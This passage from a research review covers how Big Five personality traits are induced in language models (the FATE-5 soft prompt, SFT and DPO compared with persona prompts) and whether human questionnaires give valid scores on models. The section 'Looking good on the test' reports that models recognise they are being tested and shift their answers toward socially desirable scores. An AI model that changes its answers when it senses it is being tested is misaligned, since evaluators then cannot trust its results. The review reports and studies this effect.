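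A soft prompt consists of embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens in a model's input. A training program chooses these lists directly, so they needn't correspond to any words. In FATE-5, a small network called the encoder takes the five target scores, each from 0 to 100, and produces 64 of these lists. They go in front of the embeddings of the ordinary text:

input = [s_1, ..., s_64, embeddings of the text], where (s_1, ..., s_64) = E(b).

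Here *b* is the target profile and *E* is the encoder. Training updates the encoder and leaves the main model's weights fixed. FATE-5 therefore acts through the input, as a persona prompt does, but it still requires training, and it works only on models whose embeddings the developer can access.

Cho and colleagues trained the encoder partly on dialogue, using about 30,000 replies from BIG5-CHAT and about 16,000 Reddit comments from PANDORA. Each was paired with the comment it answered and its writer's Big Five scores. Training adjusts the encoder to make each reply more probable when the model has the matching profile, much as in SFT.

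The encoder also learns from questionnaires, through what Cho and colleagues call the survey loss. Nobody has filled in a questionnaire for every possible profile, so they calculate what the answers should be. If the target score for a trait is *b*, the answer on a scale from 1 to 5 is

round(1 + 4 × b / 100)

for an ordinary item, and

round(5 − 4 × b / 100)

for a reverse-keyed one. With a target of 80 for extraversion, the answer to "is talkative" is 4.2, which rounds to 4. The answer to "is reserved" is 1.8, which rounds to 2. The encoder is penalised whenever the model finds the calculated answer improbable. The items come from the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, and the full training loss is

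L = 0.6 × L_dialogue + 0.4 × L_survey.

The soft prompt makes a model's writing less natural, so Cho and colleagues added a second stage to repair it. The model writes five versions of an utterance for a random profile. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rates how natural each one is and estimates the speaker's profile from it. The reward for each version is

reward = naturalness − λ × (error in the estimated profile),

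with λ normally set to 1. A version with a naturalness of 75 and an error of 20 gets 55, and one with a naturalness of 100 and an error of 50 gets only 50. DPO then trains a LoRA adapter to prefer the version with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. This stage uses no human writing at all.

### What FATE-5 gained over a written prompt

Cho and colleagues tested FATE-5 on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B. They gave two speakers random profiles, had them talk for ten turns, and asked raters which speaker showed more of a given trait. Raters who guessed would be right half the time. The raters also scored how natural the dialogue was, and Cho and colleagues converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

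The human raters were 59 online workers, who judged only dialogues from Llama 3 8B. Three language models judged a larger set. The last column of the table shows the typical error, in points out of 100, when Cho and colleagues assigned a random profile and recovered it with questionnaires. In DPG, a small network produces LoRA matrices from the target profile.

| Method, on Llama 3 8B | Trait accuracy, people | Naturalness, people | Trait accuracy, LLM judges | Naturalness, LLM judges | Profile error |
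|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big5-Scaler prompt | 73.3 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 39.4 | 20.7 |
| Activation steering | 78.5 | 20.2 | 77.3 | 2.6 | 28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 14.7 | 28.8 |
| DPG | 69.9 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.8 | 28.5 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 43.0 | 10.5 |

Human raters scored FATE-5 5.4 points higher than the written prompt on trait accuracy and 6.6 points lower on naturalness. Neither difference is reliable, because the raters judged only ten dialogues per method. About 20 workers rated each dialogue, so the individual ratings are fairly dependable, but each dialogue still counts for a tenth of the result. Changing one from completely misleading to completely clear would have raised accuracy by ten points.

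FATE-5's advantage was larger in the language-model judges' ratings of 100 dialogues per method. Its trait accuracy was about 12 points above the prompt's on Llama, 11 on Gemma and 21 on OLMo. On naturalness, FATE-5 scored slightly higher than the prompt on Llama and OLMo, but on Gemma it scored 39.1 and the prompt scored 54.1.

The difference is clearest on the questionnaires. FATE-5's profile error was 10.5 on Llama, 8.9 on Gemma and 12.4 on OLMo, compared with 20.7, 18.0 and 25.4 for the written prompt. Always scoring 50 would give an expected error of 28.9.

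PsychAdapter and DPG were trained on the same dialogues as FATE-5 but without the survey loss. Their errors ranged from 27.3 to 39.8 across the three models, so they were mostly no better than always answering 50. The written prompt, which needs no training, had lower errors than both on every model.

### Human text or calculated answers?

Cho and colleagues also tested FATE-5 with parts removed. When they trained the encoder without the survey loss, trait accuracy on Llama fell from 75.3 to 51.3, about the level of guessing, even though they kept the 46,000 human-grounded dialogues and the second stage. Without the survey loss, training the soft prompt on the dialogues had almost no effect that the judges could detect.

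Training a soft prompt on questionnaires most likely improves conversation because the model already connects questionnaire answers with how people talk. It has learned from ordinary text that someone who agrees with "is talkative" tends to talk a lot. The survey loss pushes the soft prompt towards whatever input makes the model answer like a talkative person, and the model's existing knowledge of such people then shapes the conversation. On this view, the soft prompt is a persona prompt tuned on a questionnaire, so its success is only weak evidence in favour of human data.

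The dialogues do contain recognisable traits, however. PsychAdapter learned from them without any survey loss, and language-model judges picked the right speaker 77.0% of the time, slightly more often than with FATE-5. People picked the right speaker 71.2% of the time. PsychAdapter could learn these traits where the soft prompt couldn't, but its writing became much worse. The experiment didn't include an encoder trained on the survey loss alone, which would show how much the dialogues add to FATE-5. It also didn't separate the human-written Reddit comments from the model-written BIG5-CHAT replies.

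The profile errors also favour FATE-5 because it is the only method in the table trained to answer questionnaires, an advantage that has little to do with personality. Cho and colleagues tested it on two questionnaires it hadn't seen, the ten-item TIPI and the BFI-2, and worded the questions more conversationally, so the model had learned more than a fixed set of digits. But the BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI, which was in the training data, and all these questionnaires measure the same five traits. If a prompt that contains "talkative" makes the test circular, as Li and colleagues argue, then thousands of training steps on questionnaire items must do so too.

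That leaves the dialogues as the fairer test, and their result depends on the prompt. For one comparison, Cho and colleagues wrote a numeric prompt that adds a few words to each score, such as "imaginative, curious, and open to new experiences" after an openness of 75. With the same judges, this prompt scored 69.0 for trait accuracy and 46.2 for naturalness, compared with 63.7 and 39.4 for Big5-Scaler. This small change closes almost half of the gap to FATE-5 in trait accuracy and makes the prompted dialogues more natural than FATE-5's. The remaining gap in trait accuracy is about six points, which could easily be chance with 100 dialogues.

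Cho and colleagues may also have tested weak versions of the other trained methods. They rebuilt PsychAdapter, DPG and steering themselves because no existing software fitted the experiment. Their PsychAdapter keeps the model's own weights frozen and acts only on the middle half of its layers, whereas the original also trains LoRA weights and uses nearly every layer. The steering vectors were probably too strong, since their text scored only 2.6 out of 100 for naturalness. A lower setting would have produced readable text but lost some trait accuracy.

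FATE-5 has the same trade-off. When Cho and colleagues raised λ to 2, so that the reward put more weight on getting the profile right, trait accuracy rose to 78.7 and naturalness dropped from 43.0 to 32.5. Naturalness fell further, to 19.4, when they set λ to 0, although that setting should have favoured it. The judge could give only five different naturalness ratings, so most sets of candidates ended in a tie, and only 37 of the 200 profiles produced a pair to train on.

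### Does the answer change with size?

Krabbe and Shi, and Cho and colleagues, used models with 7 to 13 billion weights, while Li and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion. Many commercial assistants are more capable than any of these, so they may have less need for training.

*Profile-LLM* (2025) tested models from Google's Gemma 3 family. A minimal prompt did not improve the trait scores of the one-billion-parameter version, but the 27-billion-parameter version adjusted its scores when the prompt changed from "a bit" of a trait to "very". The researchers attributed the difference to how well each model understands personality. A study that uses only small models may therefore overstate the need for training, because prompts can fail on them for a reason that wouldn't apply to a larger model.

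Li and colleagues' results don't show this simple trend. Compared with the one-line prompt, SFT widened the gap between high and low scores on the BFI by 0.1 on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.3 on the 70-billion one. On the IPIP-NEO, the gains were zero and 0.2. But on the larger model, where SFT gained more, the prompt from Jiang and colleagues matched SFT on the IPIP-NEO and did slightly better on the BFI.

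Questionnaires may soon be unable to show whether training beats prompting for strong models. Prompted with only a list of adjectives, Llama 3 70B averaged 5.0 and 1.0 on the BFI, the highest and lowest possible scores. Training could not improve on these scores, so any advantage would have to appear in conversation, where people can compare two models without knowing which was trained and which was prompted.

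## Do personality questionnaires give reliable and valid results on models?

Most comparisons of training and prompting depend on questionnaire scores. Psychologists check a questionnaire on the kind of people who will answer it before they trust its scores, but the BFI and the IPIP-NEO were designed for humans. Researchers have now run most of the usual checks on language models. The larger chat models pass many of them, but partly because of how the researchers set up the tests.

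### What psychologists check

A scale is internally consistent if its items agree with one another. For example, people who call themselves talkative should usually also say they are full of energy. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items, *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gives the formula as

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσ_i² / σ_X²),

where σ_i² is the variance of the answers to item *i* and σ_X² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. Take a scale of four items, each with a variance of 1. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. If the answers tend to rise and fall together, the totals spread out more. With a total variance of 10,

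α = 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80.

Psychologists usually regard 0.7 as adequate, and long scales reach it easily. The items in this example have an average correlation of 0.5, but each of the five 60-item scales in the full IPIP-NEO would reach 0.80 with an average correlation of only 0.06.

Validity requires other evidence. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree, so extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should correlate strongly with extraversion on the BFI. Discriminant validity means that tests of different traits correlate much less. Criterion validity means that a score relates to something outside the test as theory predicts. For example, people who score high on agreeableness should be less aggressive.

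A test that works in one group may not work in another. Psychologists describe the answer to an item as

answer = a + λ × trait + error,

where *a* is a baseline and λ, the loading, is how far the answer moves when the trait rises by one unit. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. If λ for "is talkative" were 0.8 in people and 0.1 in a model, the model's answer would contain almost no information about its extraversion. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse.

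### Which models passed?

Serapio-García and colleagues ran most of these checks on 18 models. Alpha and correlations need many respondents, so they treated each of 1,250 combinations of self-description, instruction and rating scale as a separate respondent. One simulated respondent, for example, blogged about saltwater aquariums, was allergic to peanuts and rated items from A to E. They gave every questionnaire to the same respondents so that they could correlate scores on one test with scores on another. The tests were the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 questionnaires on related matters such as mood and aggression. Each model gave 523,750 answers.

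The six base models, which had no instruction tuning, had poor reliability. Alpha for PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, while the reliability measures for its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM 62B, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. A negative alpha means the items' scores tend to move in opposite directions. This can happen when some prompts make a model agree more with everything, which raises its scores on ordinary items and lowers them on reverse-keyed ones.

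The table shows the validity results for some of the models. The gap is the average difference between a trait's correlation with the same trait on the other questionnaire and the absolute values of its correlations with the other four traits there.

| Model | Correlation with the same trait | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
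| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Serapio-García and colleagues wanted a gap of at least 0.40. Five of the 18 models reached it: the four in the table and Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, another instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

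However, even these models partly mixed the traits together. The average strength of the correlation between different traits, found by subtracting the gap from the first number, is 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In people, according to Serapio-García and colleagues, the Big Five are only weakly correlated. The models may partly have been sorting the simulated respondents into pleasant and unpleasant characters, which would move all five scores at once.

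The evidence for criterion validity consists of strong correlations between the model's answers to different questionnaires. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity, and research on people links it to both. But the model answered all the questionnaires under the same prompts, and a model that understands how "hardworking" and "ambitious" are related can produce such a correlation without having either quality. Serapio-García and colleagues themselves suggest that the models' skill at understanding language explains these results.

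They also counted a correlation as a success if it was stronger than the one found in people. This is lenient, because a correlation that is too strong may reflect a stereotype. Behaviour would be a better criterion. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that Big Five scores did not predict behaviour in 11 models.

### Respondents made of prompts

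Alpha can't be calculated from answers that are all the same. The people in a psychologist's sample already differ from one another, but a researcher testing a model has to create the differences. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a questionnaire without a persona. The answers to most items never varied, even when the researchers raised the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random.

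Personas solve this problem, but they can also determine the result. Imagine four items about cheerfulness and two prompts, one describing a cheerful person and one a gloomy person. The model answers 4 to every item under the first prompt and 2 under the second. If half the respondents get each prompt, every item has a variance of 1. The total scores are 16 and 8, so their variance is 16, and

α = 4/3 × (1 − 4/16) = 1.

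This is a perfect score, and it shows only that the model understood two descriptions.

Something similar probably happens in real studies. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models personas with different levels of ADHD traits and had them answer a questionnaire about those traits. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the scores, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. This is useful for keeping a model in a role, but it also means that nearly all the differences between respondents came from the personas the researchers assigned. The share for wording also depends partly on how much the personas differed, since the same effect of wording would be a larger share of the variance among more similar personas.

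Alpha can also remain high when the answers vary much less than people's do. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model answered questionnaires about using computers and mobile devices. Alpha was about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human figure, although the items varied only about half as much as in people. Halving every variance in the four-item example leaves alpha at 0.80, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the variances. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* warns that a simulated population can get a high alpha from stereotyped profiles in which all the items move together.

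Conversely, alpha can be low when personas are too similar. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found satisfactory alphas for most scales in a set of generated personas, but lower ones for neuroticism and psychoticism when the traits were exaggerated. The researchers suggest that exaggeration made the personas inconsistent. Another possible explanation is that if every persona is extremely neurotic, they hardly differ in neuroticism, which alone could lower alpha.

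### Do the items still measure five traits?

Using alpha assumes that a scale's items measure the same thing, an assumption Sühr and colleagues tested. They gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 100 personas, each made up of a few statements about a person's life, such as being vegan and doing yoga every day. The average alpha was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with 0.87 in people.

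The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers vary together. In people, the BFI-2 items form five groups, one for each trait, and answers to the reverse-keyed items move in the opposite direction. None of the models reproduced this pattern. GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items, and the other two showed less.

Sühr and colleagues also measured how well the expected structure fitted the answers, using an index called CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should be at least 0.95. When they treated each trait as one factor, the CFI was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people. Including the three narrower parts of each BFI-2 trait raised the CFI to 0.90 for people but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT-4. They concluded that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models, and that the alphas can't be taken as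 evidence of reliability.

The first conclusion may partly result from the personas used. A liking for yoga and a job in marketing indicate little about conscientiousness or neuroticism, so the prompts may not have varied all five traits enough for the traits to show up. A researcher could probably get five clear factors from a strong model by prompting for each trait independently, but those factors would only reflect the structure of the prompts. Neither experiment could show what structure, if any, the model has on its own.

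*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable result but has a related problem. It tested GPT and Llama models on a questionnaire about whether people find online product recommendations useful and easy to use. The models generally met the standards for validity, although Llama 2 fell short on convergent validity. To create different respondents, the researchers picked a random first question, gave it a random answer, and had the model answer the rest in turn with all the earlier answers in view. If the first answer was a 7, a model that tends to answer consistently would probably give high answers to related questions. Correlations between answers would then arise largely because the model could see the earlier ones.

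Human-like average scores are also weak evidence that a questionnaire is valid for a model. Human averages on the Big Five are often near the middle of the scale, and in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite in *Position* they ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A respondent who agrees with every item can also score near the middle, because agreeing with reverse-keyed items lowers the score.

### Agreeing with opposites

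Sühr and colleagues also measured how often models agree with statements that contradict each other. They reversed the scores on reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average on ordinary items. A consistent person gets about 0, and someone who chooses 5 for everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. More than a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, and GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of the people.

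We can learn little from 2023 models about how newer ones handle contradictory items. But the test is easy to run, and a comparison of trained and prompted models should include it.

Changes that shouldn't matter can also affect the scores. In their survey, Dong and colleagues describe an experiment in which rewording the prompt changed the scores significantly for almost all models and traits. In other studies they cover, temperature also affected the scores, though how much depended on the model.

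The order of the items usually matters less. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), models playing various personas answered an 18-item questionnaire five times, with the items shuffled each time. All five results were identical for 61% of the 9,000 trait scores and varied by no more than a third of a point for another 17%. But the largest difference was 2.67 points, enough to turn a low score into a high one. The researchers used the median of the five results, which is an easy precaution.

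### Has the model seen the test before?

The BFI is widely available online, so a model may have learned its items in training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on the BFI and three other questionnaires. In one task, they removed the most informative word from each item and asked the model to fill it in. Many words could complete "I see myself as someone who is...", so a correct answer suggests that the model has memorized the item. GPT-5 recovered 84% of the missing BFI words, compared with an average of 34% for all the models.

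Han and colleagues also asked models to pick the answer that would produce a given score. On the BFI, GPT-5's average error was 0.00 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers. They treat this as another sign of contamination, but it is weaker evidence than the missing-word results. Choosing "disagree strongly" for "is reserved" to get a high extraversion score only requires understanding the item and knowing that it is reverse-keyed. Most models could also match items to traits almost perfectly, but that only requires knowing what the words mean.

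Exact recall was much less common. When Han and colleagues gave models only the name of the BFI and an item's number, the models produced text with an average similarity of 0.36 to the real item, compared with 0.32 for a general description of the trait.

Models probably don't need to have memorised a questionnaire to get extreme scores on it. Llama 3.1 70B correctly filled in only 19% of the missing BFI words, yet the closely related Llama 3 70B reached both ends of the BFI scale when prompted with a list of adjectives. The greater danger is that a model recognises the kind of test it is taking and answers accordingly.

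### Looking good on the test

People often give answers that make them look good, especially when they know what a test is for. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same tendency in models. The study used a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items the model received at once, starting a new session for each batch. It is hard to tell what the test is about from one item, but obvious from 20. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

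| Trait | 1 item at a time | 20 items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction that people generally consider desirable. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, a very large effect. The other models also shifted, and larger and newer ones tended to shift more. Between one item and ten, scores changed by 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3.

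Salecha and colleagues think the models infer that someone is testing them. When shown five items from a personality questionnaire, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 correctly identified where the items came from more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality questionnaire had about the same effect as showing it five items, even when it saw only one question. This supports their explanation, since a single question gives the model no earlier answers to be consistent with.

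Memorised wording and a habit of agreeing can't fully explain the effect. It remained when the researchers paraphrased or shuffled the items, and rewriting all the items in reverse-keyed form only reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations. Alpha stayed above 0.8 for every trait, but a consistent bias can raise alpha if some respondents have more of it than others.

This bias is large enough to distort a comparison of training and prompting. Showing GPT-4 more items at once changed its scores by an average of 0.82 points, while training gained only 0.2 or 0.3 points over a one-line prompt on the larger model in the BIG5-CHAT experiments. The comparison is still fair if the bias affects both methods equally, but training could make a model more or less sensitive to being tested. Giving one item at a time, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem.

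Another possible remedy is a forced-choice format, in which the respondent chooses between statements instead of rating each one, and so cannot agree with everything. If both statements are equally flattering, neither choice makes the respondent look better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to models, using a graded version in which the respondent also indicates how strong the preference is. According to *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024), research on questionnaires found that graded choices fit psychologists' models better than ratings do and agree slightly better with other people's judgments of the respondent.

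With simple scoring, nobody can score high on every trait in a forced-choice questionnaire, because choosing an extraverted statement over a conscientious one raises the extraversion score instead of the conscientiousness score. Psychologists have statistical methods to correct for this, but these methods make the results harder to calculate and explain.

The response format doesn't always change the findings. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and decide how each would handle their emotions. In one version it chose one of three strategies, and in the other it rated all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between a trait and a strategy had the same direction in both versions. But the characters had assigned personalities, so this result is weak evidence of how format affects a model without a persona.

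### Tests made for models

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* introduces TRAIT, a test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions that replaces general statements about the self with concrete situations. Instead of rating itself as organised, a model might have to choose what to do about an untidy desk. Dong and colleagues report that changing the order of the options has little effect on the answers, but this stability doesn't show that the test measures a personality. So many questions are harder to memorise than 44, though a developer could still train a model on them. A choice in an imaginary situation is also still only a statement about behaviour.

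*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted the MMPI-2, a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. It has built-in checks for respondents who tend to say "true" to everything or who give inconsistent answers to similar items. The study excluded Falcon-7B Instruct because it answered "true" 96% of the time. For most of the other models, alpha was around 0.8, much as in people. Alpha began to fall when a model's score for inconsistent answers reached about 60, and it was untrustworthy above 80, the usual limit for people.

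These checks are useful because they can reject a bad set of answers that an ordinary inventory would turn into a normal-looking profile, but they can't establish that the remaining profiles are valid. To test validity, Vasiliuk and colleagues added descriptions to the prompt and checked whether the scores moved in the expected direction. Strong descriptions raised the intended score in 98% to 100% of cases with large instruction-tuned models, but a model told that it has no illusions about its chances of success should score higher on depression anyway. They also argue that the MMPI disguises its purpose, but their prompt includes the phrase "my test result", which partly reveals it.

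The MMPI scores also can't be compared with patients' scores, because Vasiliuk and colleagues recalculated the scale from the answers of 41 language models. Normally, 50 represents the average person and every 10 points is one standard deviation. On the recalculated scale, a depression score of 60 means one standard deviation above the average for those models under those prompts.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to avoid questionnaire answers by measuring traits from a model's activations. For each trait, they run the model with a prompt that encourages the trait, one that discourages it, and a neutral one. An LLM judge rates the first two sets of replies from 0 to 100. The researchers then work out how far the average activations for the neutral prompt lie along the line from the discouraging prompt to the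 encouraging one:

c = (v_n · v_p) / (v_p · v_p),

score = s_low + c × (s_high − s_low).

Here *v_p* is the persona vector for the trait, and *v_n* runs from the discouraging prompt's activations to the neutral prompt's. The judge's average ratings are *s_low* and *s_high*. If *v_p* is (4, 2) and *v_n* is (1, 1), then c = 6/20 = 0.3. With ratings of 10 and 90, the neutral score is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34.

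Ma and colleagues report that these scores are much more stable than questionnaire scores when the questions or role-play instructions change. The method still depends on persona prompts to define the two ends of the scale and on another model to rate them, so an error in either would affect the result. Because stable scores can still be invalid, researchers would also have to compare them with something independent, such as how the model writes in ordinary conversations.

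Sühr and colleagues go further in *Position* and propose that researchers stop testing models for human traits unless there is good evidence that the traits apply to them. They would instead build tests around the ways models actually differ, since anxiety may be meaningless for a model and some differences between models may have no human equivalent. This would suit a company that wants to monitor its own assistant, but not a social scientist who needs a simulated introvert and so has to compare the model with human introverts on the same trait.

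## How closely do the induced profiles resemble human ones?

A simulated population can resemble a real one in three ways, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. First, its traits can correlate as they do in people, so that anxious characters, for example, tend to be less outgoing. Second, its scores can be spread out as people's are, with most characters near the middle and few at the extremes. Third, each character can match the profile the researcher asked for on all five traits rather than just one.

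### Do the traits go together as they do in people?

Li and colleagues base much of their claim to realism on correlations between traits. They calculated the correlation between each pair of traits in about 619,000 people's answers to the IPIP-NEO. They did the same for models given a one-line prompt, models trained with SFT and models trained with DPO, then measured how far each set of correlations was from the human one.

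Five traits make ten pairs. A correlation matrix lists each pair twice, plus a diagonal of 1s where each trait meets itself. The distance between two matrices, called the Frobenius norm of their difference, is

distance = √(Σ (r_model − r_human)²),

with the sum taken over all 25 entries. Li and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 10. In fact the diagonals always match, so even if all the other entries were wrong by 2, the largest possible error, the distance would only be √80, or 8.9. Dividing a distance by √20 gives the typical error in a single correlation, which is easier to interpret.

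| Method | Distance from people | Typical error per correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 2.10 | 0.47 |
| SFT | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| DPO | 2.06 | 0.46 |

SFT comes closest to the human correlations between traits, but its error of 0.35 is large given how weak those correlations are. A model whose five traits were completely unrelated would have a typical error equal to the typical size of the human correlations, which is probably below 0.35, so it would probably have a smaller error than SFT. DPO hardly differs from the prompt, so the result doesn't favour training in general.

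It is also unclear how Li and colleagues calculated the models' correlations. They say they used their main table of questionnaire results, but for each setting that table gives only the score of the trait being set. It doesn't show, for instance, how agreeable the model was when set to high extraversion. If they had paired the table's high scores with each other and its low scores with each other, every correlation would be strongly positive, including those with neuroticism, which doesn't fit the distances. They probably used all five trait scores from each run.

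If so, each model had ten settings (five traits, each high or low), repeated five times. The repeats gave almost identical scores, so they add little information. As a rough guide, a correlation based on ten independent observations can easily be off by 0.6 in either direction, while the typical errors of SFT and the prompt differ by only 0.12.

Setting one trait at a time causes a deeper problem. People differ on all five traits at once, and the human correlations come from those differences. In this experiment, extraversion and agreeableness can correlate only if setting a trait also shifts others that nobody asked to change. Suppose that setting extraversion moves it up or down by 2 points and moves agreeableness by 0.3 in the same direction. Suppose also that setting agreeableness does the reverse, and that the other settings affect neither trait. The correlation across the ten settings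 is then

(4 × 2 × 0.3) / (2 × 2² + 2 × 0.3²) = 2.4 / 8.18 = 0.29.

Without the spillover, it would be 0. A developer would normally want a method that changes only the requested trait, but a method scores better on this test if it has spillover of the right size.

SFT might reproduce the spillover accurately because of how its training data was selected. Li and colleagues sorted the Facebook posts by extraversion and let the other four traits vary freely. The "high" third would therefore also tend to reflect outgoing writers' typical levels of the other traits, and a model could learn that pattern from the resulting dialogues. A prompt that names a single trait relies on what the model already associates with it. However, the posts' scores are probably estimates based on wording, so the pattern may reflect which kinds of vocabulary go together rather than which traits do.

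Copying whole profiles from real people avoids the problem, because those profiles already contain the right correlations between traits. The result then depends only on whether the model follows the profiles.

### Are the scores spread out like people's?

After SFT on BIG5-CHAT, Llama 3 70B averaged 5.0 on the BFI when traits were set high and 1.3 when they were set low. In the human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. If the standard deviation is about 0.8, a score of 5.0 is 1.7 to 2.6 standard deviations above those averages. On a bell curve, between one person in 20 and one in 240 would score that high, while the trained model does so every time a trait is set high.

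If half of these models were set high and half low, their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.85, more than twice the human figure. But the scores would barely vary within each half, and none would fall in the middle. The one-line prompt also produces too much spread overall and too little variation within each half.

Without a persona, the same models score much more like ordinary people, and Li and colleagues report that the scores fall within one standard deviation of the human averages. On the BFI, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.0 or 3.1 on every trait. The larger model scored 4.4 for openness and conscientiousness, 4.6 for agreeableness and 2.1 for neuroticism, which would describe a pleasant and well-adjusted person. But this is only one respondent, so its scores can't show whether a population of such respondents would vary as people do.

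More detailed settings may not be enough to fix the exaggeration. In *Correcting Systematic Bias in LLM-Generated Dialogues Using Big Five Personality Traits*, Sparrenberg, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini write dialogues from trait levels that followed the distribution in a human population. The traits in the dialogues deviated from that distribution, especially at the extremes. They suspect that the model's training and alignment caused this, and they correct for it by rescaling the trait levels before putting them in the prompt.

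The correction adjusts the request to offset the model's error. If a request for 80 out of 100 produces a character who scores 90, and a request for 70 produces one who scores 80, a researcher who wants 80 should ask for 70. According to Sparrenberg and colleagues, the corrected dialogues matched the expected distribution more closely. But the method only works if the model responds differently to different requests. If every request above 60 produced a 95, rescaling could not recover the intermediate scores. The method also depends on accurate measurement, since any error in scoring the dialogues would carry over into the correction.

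Induced profiles aren't always more extreme than human ones. In Serapio-García and colleagues' tests, the gap between high and low scores shrank when the prompt set all five traits at once, and it shrank more in a small model than in a large one. A researcher who tuned the strength of a prompt on one trait at a time could therefore end up with characters who are too mild when the prompt sets all five.

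There is also evidence of too little variation outside questionnaires. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked people and language models to rate tweets on qualities such as formality and carefulness. The models' ratings varied less than people's, and the spread of their ratings for a given tweet was only weakly related to the spread of people's. The researchers point out that the comparison is uneven, because they asked many people but prompted the same model many times, which is more like asking one person repeatedly. Personas are supposed to solve this problem, but they can't if the model gives every extravert a 5.0, because characters with the same trait level also need to differ from each other.

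### Can a model reproduce a whole profile?

Rajput and colleagues tested this most directly, using the student Essays. Five high-or-low labels make 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles.

OpenAI's filters for personal data rejected about 300 of the essays, and 1,652 of the rest went into training. In SFT, the prompt asked for an essay by a person with a given profile, and the model learned to reproduce the essay that a student with that profile had written. For DPO, each student's essay was the preferred answer, and three essays by students with other profiles were the rejected ones. Rajput and colleagues also tried ORPO, a related method that doesn't need a frozen copy of the original model.

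Each model was told to answer items from the IPIP-NEO as a person with one of the 32 profiles. An average above 3 on a trait counted as high, and a model matched a profile only if all five traits came out as requested. The untuned models got the same instruction, so the test again compared a persona prompt alone with a persona prompt plus training. The table shows how many of the 32 profiles each version matched.

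| Model | Untuned | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

An untuned model had the best result, matching 3 of 32 profiles. Across all five models, the untuned and SFT versions each matched seven profiles in total. Random guessing would match one profile per model on average and three or more about 8% of the time, so one or two of the 18 results in the table could be expected to be that high by chance.

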